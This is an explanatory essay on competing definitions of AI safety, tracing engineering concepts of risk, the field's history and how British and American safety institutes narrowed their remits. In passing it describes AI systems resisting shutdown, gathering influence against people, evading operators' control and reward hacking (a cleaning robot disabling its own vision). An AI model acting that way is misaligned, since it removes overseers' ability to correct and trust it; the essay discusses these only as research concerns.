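# What AI safety should cover: the case for including how AI is made, deployed and used

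## What do the competing definitions of AI safety say?

AI safety is a field of research, engineering and policy that aims to prevent artificial intelligence from causing harm. It includes technical work, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release, and work on the laws and institutions that govern AI companies. People in the field disagree about which harms it covers. Some use a narrow definition, limited to preventing catastrophe, mostly from systems more advanced than today's, while others use a wide one that includes harm of any scale from the creation, deployment and use of AI. Engineers had a settled meaning of "safe" long before either definition existed.

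Current expert usage falls in the middle. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the agenda in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). It includes loss of control over AI systems, AI help with biological weapons, AI-generated sexual abuse imagery and the mental health of chatbot users. None of its seven policy areas concerns the people who label training data or the water that data centres consume.

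### Harm, hazard and risk

Much of AI safety's vocabulary comes from system safety, the engineering discipline that finds, analyses and reduces risks of harm from a whole system, including its users and setting. System safety spread through nuclear power, aviation and similar industries between the 1950s and the 1980s.

Safety in the traditional sense covers only harm to human health, property and the environment, according to *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025). Harm to health includes severe psychological injury as well as burns and broken bones. A leaked medical record or an unfair loan refusal can hurt someone badly without being a safety matter in this sense.

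A hazard is a situation from which harm can follow. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, defines it more strictly as a system state that will lead to an accident in the worst surrounding conditions. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies her definition to AI. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2024) gives the example of a car's software misreading a "slow down" sign in fog. The misreading is the hazard, and it leads to harm only under further conditions, such as someone crossing the road ahead. Leveson's definition focuses on what engineers can change. They cannot clear the road, but they can redesign the car so that it never enters the dangerous state or recovers in time.

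Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. The simplest formula multiplies them:

risk = likelihood × severity

Suppose one fault has a 1 in 100 chance each year of injuring 10 people, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of injuring 10,000. Both come to 0.1 expected injuries a year, yet a town might well accept the first and refuse the second. The numbers are also hard to obtain for AI, because likelihood depends on how people will use a tool, which nobody knows in advance. This is even harder for general-purpose AI, such as a large language model, which can do many kinds of task. Habli points out that developers often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose for such models, and without one there is little basis for calculating the risk.

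No useful machine is free of risk, so engineers call a system safe when the remaining risk is acceptable. Habli accordingly defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The definition does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Habli treats that as a social judgement, which depends on who must find the risk acceptable and what other considerations apply. HeSays the people exposed to the risk, or representatives they trust, should take part in the judgement. Assurance means gathering and checking evidence that a system meets stated requirements. The results often go into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place.

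Where an AI system is used matters because engineers regard safety as a property of a whole system in its setting. Leveson's first lesson is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A part can reliably do the wrong thing, and an unreliable part may do no damage if something else catches its errors. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common score for a model's accuracy, applies this to AI. Benchmarks for "fairness" or "alignment" test the model, which is one component, and accidents can happen when no component has failed.

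*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) describes Dora, a voice assistant that holds telephone consultations with patients of Britain's National Health Service. Researchers who studied Dora found considerable benefits and one unexpected danger. If Dora takes all the easy cases, clinicians see only the difficult ones and could burn out sooner, and burnt-out clinicians make more mistakes. Dora could therefore leave patients worse off even if it passed every test of its own performance.

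### Catastrophic and existential risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths, whether or not humanity survives. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic but not existential. An existential outcome can also happen without anyone being killed. For example, humanity would lose its prospects if AI systems took control of the world and people could never regain it.

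That last possibility is the extreme form of what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The usual argument for taking it seriously has three steps. More capable systems will pursue longer-term goals with less supervision. Almost any such goal is easier to reach with more resources and influence. A system that gathers these may then come into conflict with people who want them for something else or who want to switch it off.

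The engineers' formula, which multiplies likelihood by severity, is hard to apply to existential risk. There is no precedent from which to estimate the likelihood, and the severity is so great that even a tiny likelihood gives a large product. Researchers who work on existential risk have nonetheless borrowed from system safety. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends hazard analysis that looks beyond single causes to factors such as an organisation's safety culture. It describes safety as an emergent property of a complex sociotechnical system, in which technology, people and organisations affect each other.

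### The life of a general-purpose model

The definitions differ in how much of an AI system's history they cover, so it helps to follow one large language model from beginning to end.

Making AI begins in mines, which supply the metals for specialised computer chips. A developer, the organisation that builds the model, needs tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips, housed in data centres that use electricity and, in many cases, water for cooling. Developers also collect text and images from across the internet, and data workers clean and label them, rate a model's answers or moderate content. Some spend their days looking at violent or sexual material to help train filters that detect it.

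Bengio and colleagues describe two main stages of training. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples. In post-training, the developer prepares the model for use, for instance by having people compare answers and adjusting the model towards the ones they prefer. Both stages together now cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system.

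The developer then combines the model with a chat window, content filters and other software, and releases it. The developer can keep the model on its own machines and give people access over the internet, or publish the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use, which might be the developer or a bank that wants a customer-service chatbot. Once the system is in use, often by millions of people, it is monitored and updated.

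Retirement is the least discussed stage. A developer can switch off a model that it kept on its own machines, but no one can recall published weights. Casper and Mindermann treat the resulting spread of risk as irreversible. Worn-out chips also become electronic waste.

Upstream harm is harm done before a system's release, such as injuries to data workers or damage to places where companies mine minerals or run data centres. Systemic harm builds up after release across a society or its institutions, and no one can trace it to a single output or user.

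### Four definitions, five test cases

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish three definitions of the field. The first defines AI safety as the prevention of catastrophic harm, chiefly from future systems. They find this usage in research agendas and organisations' mission statements. The second treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, covering work that uses that discipline's methods: identifying hazards, estimating how likely they are, and proposing ways to reduce them. The third, which they favour, includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems.

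A fourth definition comes from *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026), a literature review for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that supports engineering safety. In the review, safe adoption depends on the safety of a system's creation and ongoing use as well as its deployment. The supply chain it describes runs from natural resources through hardware, data and models to outputs. In *An End-to-End View of AI Safety*, Coldicutt shortens the definition to "safe supply chains, safe deployment, and ongoing safe operation".

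| Test case | Preventing catastrophe | Branch of engineering | Reducing any harm | End-to-end safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model evades its operators | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model helps someone make a bioweapon | Yes | Partly: deliberate harm is a security matter | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot worsens a user's mental illness | No | Yes, if the injury is severe | Yes | Yes |
| Training material traumatises a content moderator | No | Only if the analysis includes how the system is made | Yes | Yes |
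| A data centre drains a local aquifer | No | Only if the analysis includes the data centre | Yes | Yes |

Whether a case belongs in the first column depends on the scale of harm it could lead to. A model that evades its operators' control may do no immediate damage, but it belongs there because of what a more capable model could do. One user's illness does not belong there, though a chatbot that harmed millions of people might.

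The engineering column is the hardest to fill in. Habli separates accidents, where the harm is unintended, from security events, where it is intended and malicious, so the bioweapon case belongs partly to the security profession. AI researchers have mostly dropped this division. Bengio and colleagues, for example, include malicious misuse in their definition of an AI system's safety. Whether work belongs in the engineering column also depends on its method. An engineer's tests of whether a model evades monitoring qualify, but a philosopher's argument about why advanced systems would seek power does not, even though both aim to prevent the same event.

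The harms to the moderator and the aquifer are of kinds that Fearnley and Habli list, which include trauma and environmental damage. It is less clear whether they fall within the system's boundary. Habli's definition concerns harm from the *use* of AI. It traces causes back to data collection, but the people it covers are those affected by the finished product. System safety can reach further. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes how analysts first define the losses they want to prevent, then include as much of a system's development, operation and management as they need to find the paths to those losses. An analyst can therefore bring the moderator's trauma within scope by naming it as a loss.

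The last two columns are identical, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini do mention harm to data workers and environmental harm from training as things that a safety evaluation might assess. But the two definitions classify different things. Harding and Kirk-Giannini classify research projects, so under their definition a study of moderators' trauma is AI safety research. Coldicutt and colleagues ask whether an organisation has adopted a system safely. On their view, a hospital that buys a flawless chatbot has not adopted it safely if people suffered avoidable injury in making it.

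### AI ethics and responsible AI

Researchers who study bias, privacy or surveillance have more often called their subject AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe the usual contrast in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. AI safety concentrates on robustness, long-term existential risk and alignment, the effort to make a system's behaviour match what people intend, while AI ethics concentrates on fairness, accountability, transparency and the immediate social effects of systems already in use. The two also tend to explain failures differently. If a recruitment program turns down qualified women, a safety researcher would typically look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher would look at the hiring record the program learned from and ask whose interests the objective served.

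Roytburg and Miller studied how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They took 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from the proceedings of twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and classified them by keyword. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. Still, the camps overlap, because 51% of the same authors had publication records that mixed the two vocabularies. Part of the separation may be a difference in terminology, since "transparency" in ethics and "interpretability" in safety both concern models whose workings nobody can see.

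Other writers separate AI safety from AI ethics by type of harm. Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues would assign physical and psychological harm to safety, and social, political and economic harm to the broader field of ethics. Some ethical questions are not about harm, such as whether a government has the right to let software decide who receives a benefit, however accurate the software is.

"Responsible AI" is mainly a term that companies and public bodies use for their internal rules and reviews on fairness, privacy, accountability and similar concerns. Safety is usually one of these concerns.

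### What depends on the word

Grantmakers fund AI safety as its own area, so its boundaries affect which projects can apply. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that a field's boundaries influence what its members read, whom they work with and which of them politicians treat as experts. A ministry that defines AI safety as preventing catastrophe has reason to consult specialists in alignment and biosecurity. If it adopts the end-to-end definition, it also needs people who know about occupational health and groundwater.

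Legal duties also depend on wording. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, uses the engineering sense of safety, and complying with such standards is often evidence that a company has met its legal obligations. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological" and requires the online services it covers to manage the risks of harmful content and activity. Those services therefore have to consider psychological harm to users, but the duty doesn't extend to the water used to cool their servers.

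## Was AI safety ever only about existential risk?

The first people to organise around the safety of AI concentrated on existential risk from machines that could outthink and overpower humanity. By 2016, researchers at Google and OpenAI were also using the term "AI safety" for ordinary accidents, such as a robot damaging the office it cleans. Meanwhile, many engineers worked on making machine learning reliable without calling themselves AI safety researchers, and some of this work is older than the term.

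### From Friendly AI to AI safety

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the founders' worry back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In the 1960s Good argued that a machine better than any person at intellectual work could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Organised work began in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute first aimed to build advanced AI itself. Yudkowsky called the goal "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose actions benefit humanity on the whole. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and the publicity around his book *Superintelligence* (2014) may have helped attract researchers and money.

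Much of the early research was theory about imaginary agents that maximise "utility", a number representing how good an outcome is. One puzzle was what utility the agent should assign to being switched off. If it is low, the agent will resist, and if it is high, the agent will try to provoke people into pressing the off switch. If the designers try to make the agent indifferent, it has a reason to take huge gambles and force a shutdown whenever one goes badly. This work did not require a working machine or concern the AI products of the time.

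Even Émile Torres, a philosopher who regards AI safety's aims as a danger to humanity, describes the field in *AI Safety, Explained* (2026) as an offshoot of existential risk studies. Torres accuses its founders of wanting safe superintelligence mainly as a route to a universe full of digital posthumans. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives a friendlier account, but similarly traces the field to concern from the mid-2000s about keeping hypothetical superintelligent systems controllable and beneficial.

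### How ordinary accidents came in

In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, says "AI safety" became a respectable concept in 2015 and 2016. He says computer scientists rarely discussed the harm their work might do at the time, and people worried about extinction used the phrase as a euphemism. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who has written with Critch, thinks the community adopted the label around 2015 to make its concern look legitimate, by widening it to include problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing.

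These are two colleagues' recollections, and motives are hard to document, but texts from the period fit their account. In *Transcript* (2016), Ariel Conn recounts watching all four White House symposia on AI that summer and repeatedly hearing researchers insist that the talks should cover only short-term issues. That June, Chris Olah of Google introduced a new paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016) by complaining that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative".

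The paper was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), and it became a standard reference. Its subject is accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind but the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. Amodei and colleagues describe five ways this could happen to a robot that cleans offices:

- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
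- **Reward hacking:** the designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** people can't check every item it throws away, so it must learn from occasional feedback that a sweet wrapper is rubbish and a phone is not.
- **Safe exploration:** it has to experiment in order to learn, but it should never try a wet mop on an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** it learned to clean offices, and the same habits are dangerous on a factory floor.

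The problems are harder than the examples make them sound. To prevent side effects, designers might penalise the robot for any change to the room since the start. But a robot trained this way would also try to prevent changes it didn't cause, including those made by people in the room. A better penalty would compare the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing. Yet "doing nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident.

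Amodei and colleagues say that invoking superintelligence is unnecessary for discussing such accidents and can lead to needless speculation. Critch suggests reading their paper while pretending that existential risk is ridiculous, and it still makes perfect sense. This approach would have suited anyone seeking legitimacy, but Amodei and colleagues also had a scientific reason for it. They wanted problems that researchers could test on existing systems, and expected the results to help with both short-term and long-term risks.

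The paper is ambiguous about whether fairness and privacy belong to AI safety. The introduction sets them aside, along with security, economics and policy, as different from accidents, but they appear near the end under the heading "Related Problems in Safety". That list does not include data workers or energy use. The paper's definition of an accident would not cover them either, because it concerns the behaviour of a finished system or one that is still learning. It therefore excludes harms such as a content moderator's trauma. *Concrete Problems* widened AI safety to include small harms as well as enormous ones, but it did not extend the field to upstream harm.

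Later researchers questioned even its treatment of systems in use. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Raji and Dobbe matched three of the problems with real cases and looked for what the framework had missed. They noted that it sorts problems by where the technical design process went wrong.

### A new name for the old worry

Four years after *Concrete Problems*, some people worried about extinction again wanted their own term. Critch had often heard colleagues say that self-driving car navigation was "not really AI safety", which made little sense to anyone outside their circle. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) called their subject "existential safety" instead. They wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length, and examined 29 research directions that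 might reduce it.

Critch and Krueger treat existential safety as related to ordinary safety but separate from it. A technique that prevents car crashes might also work on far more powerful systems, or it might fail on them after giving everyone a false sense of security. They observe that people often don't count fairness and accountability as safety problems, because these rarely threaten life or property directly, but add that such issues could become matters of survival if AI systems gained much more influence over the world.

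Critch took that last idea further in a blog post, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scoring research areas by how much they help prevent extinction. Accountability in machine learning gets 8 out of 10 and fairness gets 6. Robustness to unfamiliar conditions, a core topic of *Concrete Problems*, gets 1. Critch reasons that companies will pay for robustness anyway because they can't sell products without it, whereas humanity's survival will depend on how well large numbers of people and AI systems get along. Critch stresses that the scores are one person's opinion, but they show that someone can care mainly about extinction and still value work usually called AI ethics.

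The new term was meant to leave "AI safety" with its everyday meaning, which for Critch includes self-driving cars as well as superintelligence. But people never used the terms that consistently. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote an influential definition from researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, who describe machine learning safety broadly, as research that makes the technology's adoption more beneficial, but "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Krueger now thinks "AI safety" is once again shorthand for preventing extinction, even though it also covers a larger set of concerns.

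### Was the field broad first?

Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, gives the opposite history. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), she says that academics first defined the problem of safe algorithmic systems, and that trust and safety teams, the company departments that deal with abuse and harmful content, then built on their work. According to Nelson, this early work "always included a broad definition of safety", and Britain's AI Safety Institute tried to narrow that definition in 2023.

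Nelson has a good case as far as the research is concerned. People were studying dangerous automation well before anyone founded an institute for Friendly AI. *Concrete Problems* itself cites a paper, more than twenty years older, on how to formalise Isaac Asimov's rule that robots must not harm humans. It also praises a successful effort to verify the software that keeps American aircraft from colliding.

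The case is weaker for the phrase "AI safety". Albergotti writes that for most of the previous decade a small group used it for catastrophic risks, while researchers on bias and surveillance saw themselves as working in entirely separate fields. Academic descriptions from before the British institute existed support this account. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) describes AI safety as a young field that formed around fears that AI could endanger humanity. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) adds that the field's interest in society was limited to catastrophes threatening human survival. The two papers share whole sentences, so they count as one source, but both were written two years before the supposed narrowing.

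In the same article, Yudkowsky says he suspects that people who study AI bias are broadening every term for work against extinction to kill that work. But if Critch and Krueger are right, people worried about extinction started the broadening themselves, whatever happened later.

None of these accounts is based on a count of who used the phrase, when, and in what sense. On the available evidence, Nelson is right that broad research came first and probably wrong that it was called AI safety. Britain's institute could narrow the term in 2023 only because *Concrete Problems* and its successors had already widened it.

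### What the published research covers

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) used a systematic review to try to find out what researchers spend their time on, which histories of a phrase can't show. They searched two large databases of academic publications, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers whose title, abstract or keywords combined three things: a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with a stage in a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "delete". Their search ended on 1 November 2023.

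After removing duplicates, they had 2,666 papers. They added 117 more by starting from 11 influential papers and following citations to others, a method called snowball sampling. They then read titles and abstracts, followed by full texts, and discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow domain. That left 383 papers, which they sorted into eight types of risk.

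| Order | Risk type | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most papers) | Noise and outliers | A classifier fails on corrupted images or learns from wrong labels |
| 2 | Lack of monitoring | Nobody can tell how a model reached its answer |
| 3 | System misspecification | Designers misjudge what the system has to do |
| 4 | Lack of control enforcement | An agent's goals differ from what people want |
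| 5 | Unsafe exploration | A learning agent tries a dangerous action |
| 6 | Adversarial attacks | Someone tampers with inputs or training data |
| 7 | Non-stationary distributions | Conditions change after training |
| 8 (fewest papers) | Undesirable behaviour | A system alters itself or resists correction |

The few papers that directly discuss existential risk are in the last group. The fourth group includes work on a related worry, misaligned goals. Most of the field's output, though, consists of algorithms that researchers have tested on data or in simulations. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the long tradition of making aircraft, medicines and other technologies safe.

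Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see three drawbacks in presenting the field as mainly about existential risk. It may shut out researchers who care about safety for other reasons. It could mislead the public into thinking that AI safety deals only with extinction. It may also lead people who doubt predictions of extinction to oppose safety measures in general. All three are plausible, but they are arguments rather than findings, because a review of technical papers can't show whether anyone felt excluded or opposed a law. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh don't want to drop existential risk, which they call a significant area that needs continued research.

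The review leaves out much of the work that would count against its conclusion. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did not search LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where people concerned about existential risk publish much of their thinking. They included few preprints (papers posted before peer review), and they acknowledge that they may have missed work from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The review's cut-off date was also less than a year after ChatGPT's release, too early to include most research on the chatbots that now dominate the subject.

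Robustness, a system's ability to keep working when its inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or hostile, accounts for the largest group in the table and much of the sixth and seventh. This is partly because "robust" was a search term, so a paper on mislabelled data could enter the review without mentioning "AI safety". The results are good evidence that researchers do a great deal of safety work unrelated to extinction, but weaker evidence of what people mean by "AI safety".

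The review offers even less support for including how AI is made. Privacy and ethical principles appear mostly under monitoring and misspecification. None of the eight types concerns data workers' pay and health, or data centres' use of electricity and water. Someone who wants AI safety to cover these issues can cite the review to show that the field was never only about extinction, but not that it already covers them.

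### Two communities

Studies of people in AI safety give a different impression from studies of the field's papers. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examined how the community forms its beliefs and recruits members, using web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. It found overlapping groups united by concern about existential risk, effective altruism (a movement devoted to doing the most good possible) and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the distant future). The FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, also funded many of these groups in 2022, before FTX went bankrupt later that year.

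This qualitative study was designed to describe the community that holds these ideas, and it doesn't measure how many people who work on AI safety belong to that community. Insiders also don't all think alike. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts, many of whom saw a takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat. However, more of the experts disputed such standard views than the interviewers had expected.

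Where different researchers publish helps explain why Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's findings differ from those of Ahmed and colleagues. As Transformer describes in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community outside universities. A search of academic databases will therefore mostly find work by other researchers.

Roytburg and Miller counted co-authors and found that most collaborations stay within either safety or ethics. Of the papers in their sample, 44.6% matched only safety keywords, 45.9% only ethics keywords and 9.5% both. They also traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. The best-connected 1% of authors appeared on 58% of those chains, so the link between the two groups seems to depend on a small number of people.

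That is partly how co-authorship works in most fields, where a few prolific people connect everyone else. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, 52.9% of the chains still ran through the top 1%. The share of pairs of researchers, one from each group, who are within five steps of each other is a clearer sign of separation. It was 16.9%, against 21.5% with shuffled labels. The two groups are therefore separated, but less than the 58% suggests.

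Both literature studies also draw partly on *Concrete Problems*. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used it as one of their 11 starting papers, and Roytburg and Miller took safety keywords from surveys that build on its five problems. A study that bases its definition of safety research on that paper will tend to find the kinds of harm the paper named.

In March 2026 Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh published a larger comparison, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. It compares 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers. The safety papers include the 383 from their earlier review and 1,397 more, mostly from 35 laboratories and other organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The search ran to July 2025, which fills some of the gaps in the earlier review, but it still excludes blog posts. One of the two researchers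 labelled each paper from its title and abstract alone.

They found seven kinds of risk that both fields study:

- models that nobody can interpret or explain
- mistaken ideas of what a system can or should do
- unreliable benchmarks and results that others can't reproduce
- weak governance
- secrecy about training data
- data that changes after training
- malicious use

They also found five areas where both fields work on solutions, including learning people's values and preferences, defending systems against attack, and improving how people and AI systems interact. Researchers in the two fields often work on the same problem for different reasons. Ethics researchers tend to want explanations so that people can hold someone accountable after a system fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure.

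Safety papers have also grown more similar to ethics papers over the years, judging by a computer comparison of their titles and abstracts. Researchers' interests may have changed, but the similarity may also arise because more of them now write with chatbots, which makes everyone's prose more alike, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh point out.

Safety and ethics research overlap least on the harms that an end-to-end definition would add. Ethics researchers study working conditions and the environment in much more detail than safety researchers do, and the study lists the abuse of data workers as an ethics risk but doesn't include it among its examples of safety risks. Ethics researchers also often involve the people a system affects in designing or judging it, which is almost completely absent from the safety papers.

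## How have governments drawn the boundary since 2023?

Governments began to give "AI safety" an official meaning in autumn 2023, when Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Britain and the United States then founded state AI safety institutes. By June 2025 both countries had dropped "safety" from their institute's name and turned its work towards national security. Bias was part of the British institute's original remit but was later dropped, and neither institute's remit ever included the conditions of data workers.

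### Bletchley, November 2023

The British government started with a broad definition. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its guide to the event, describes AI safety as preventing and reducing the harm that AI does. It counts harm to one person as well as to the whole world, whether or not anyone intended it, and includes psychological and economic damage as well as physical injury. The definition is about as broad as the one Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour.

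The agenda was much smaller and concentrated on the misuse of "frontier AI", such as for help with a biological or cyber attack, and on loss of control over it. Frontier AI meant general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones of the day. The government left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to each country's own policy and to bodies already working on them, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe. It said this was to avoid duplicating work and that it did not want to minimise these risks.

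Officials knew about the harms they had set aside. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) refers to its October discussion paper on the risks of frontier AI and mentions chatbots that had encouraged harmful actions, promoted radical views or given biased advice.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, had objected before the agenda was final. On 7 September Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the 'AI moment'*, urged the government to adopt a broad definition and offered four groups of harm:

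- **Accidental harms:** a system fails or behaves unexpectedly, as when a self-driving car crashes or a program that sifts job applications discriminates.
- **Misuse harms:** someone uses a system maliciously, for example to generate misinformation.
- **Supply chain harms:** the making of AI does damage, through poor labour practices, environmental impacts or the improper use of personal data and protected work.
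- **Structural harms:** AI changes social, political or economic systems, for example by concentrating a market in a few companies.

The third group is what other writers call upstream harm, so a government had a definition that included it two months before the first summit. Davies and Birtwistle argued that a definition based on extreme risks would leave every existing system outside international rules. They also thought "frontier" was a poor target for regulation, because there was no agreed test for it and it would keep moving. They denied that governments had to choose between kinds of risk, because measures such as testing before release help against many of them. This last argument is strong for bias and misuse but weaker for the supply chain, because testing a finished model doesn't show what its data workers earned.

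A second paper, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023), compared AI with medicines, food, transport and energy. Regulators in those industries do far more than prevent disasters. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority aims to ensure that airlines treat passengers fairly and that the environmental impact of flying is managed. *Mission critical* also criticised accounts of "AI safety" for often overlooking AI's emissions and its use of water, land and rare minerals. But the aviation authority lists its environmental aim separately from its safety standards. The comparison is therefore a good argument for giving an AI regulator broad responsibilities, but a weaker one for calling all of them safety.

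Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union joined the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration recognises that fairness, accountability, bias and privacy need attention and calls these issues "critically important", but its joint agenda covers only the "particular safety risks" of frontier models. It lists climate and biodiversity among the fields where AI might do good. One line mentions considering safety across the AI lifecycle, which could have allowed for the inclusion of upstream harm, but the duties that follow concern testing and monitoring what models can do.

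### Britain's institute changes its name

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute during the summit. The launch release, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, promised to explore "all the risks" of new models, social harms among them. The institute was not a regulator and would not certify any system as safe. Its job was to test advanced models and do research, and the UK government gave it four areas for its first tests:

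- abilities that criminals or attackers could use
- societal impacts
- the strength of a system's safeguards
- loss of control

The AI Safety Institute's second area, societal impacts, included psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs, damage to democracy and systemic discrimination. All of these come from a system in use, and the list omits labour conditions, energy and water. It was still much broader than the summit's agenda, so Alondra Nelson's complaint that Britain narrowed AI safety in 2023 fits the summit better than the institute. The institute also acted on this area, announcing in a progress report that Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, was joining to lead the work.

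On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in a new Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also announced a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, whose subjects included the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. The other named priorities were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. In the same release, however, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change".

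Kyle repeated this to Parliament ten days later. He said in *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025) that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that the team's work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". Other parts of the department would deal with those issues through the Fairness Innovation Challenge programme and work on AI assurance. Loss of control stayed within the institute's scope, since Kyle said risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users.

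Kyle's "always" was wrong as a description of the institute's official scope. The 2023 remit names biased outputs and discrimination among the institute's testing priorities, and the institute recruited someone to lead that work. Kyle may have been right about where most of the staff's time went, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said that the focus had been on security from the start. The announcements moved work on bias elsewhere but did not mention psychological harm or privacy, which left the status of those two parts of the old list unclear.

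Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, co-author of the four-part list, was "deeply concerned" about the exclusion of bias. In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms it had earlier promised to tackle. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the New York-based AI Now Institute interpreted the change as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence. It pointed out that such systems bring security risks because attackers can exploit their weaknesses.

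### The American institute goes further

The American institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, also began with a broad remit. It was to cover risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). When the US Department of Commerce announced that plan in May 2024, it hoped that societies that "uphold human rights, safety, and trust" would write the rules for AI.

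Thirteen months later, under President Trump, the department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The centre would test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". In its 2024 announcement, the department had hoped for rules from societies that respect human rights, but it now wanted "US dominance of international AI standards".

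The new task list omits both individual rights and loss of control. The word "demonstrable" favours dangers that a laboratory can test for today, which leaves out both the diffuse social harms that critics of AI safety's founders study and the speculative risks that the founders cared about most. The change was therefore a setback for people who use the narrow definition too.

The centre has since had a turbulent year. On 2 June 2026 the president signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which has a section on the secure release of frontier models. The order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cyber-defence agency in charge of that section's tasks and gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role. The administration finished a voluntary framework for testing models in August but was still keeping it secret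 in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

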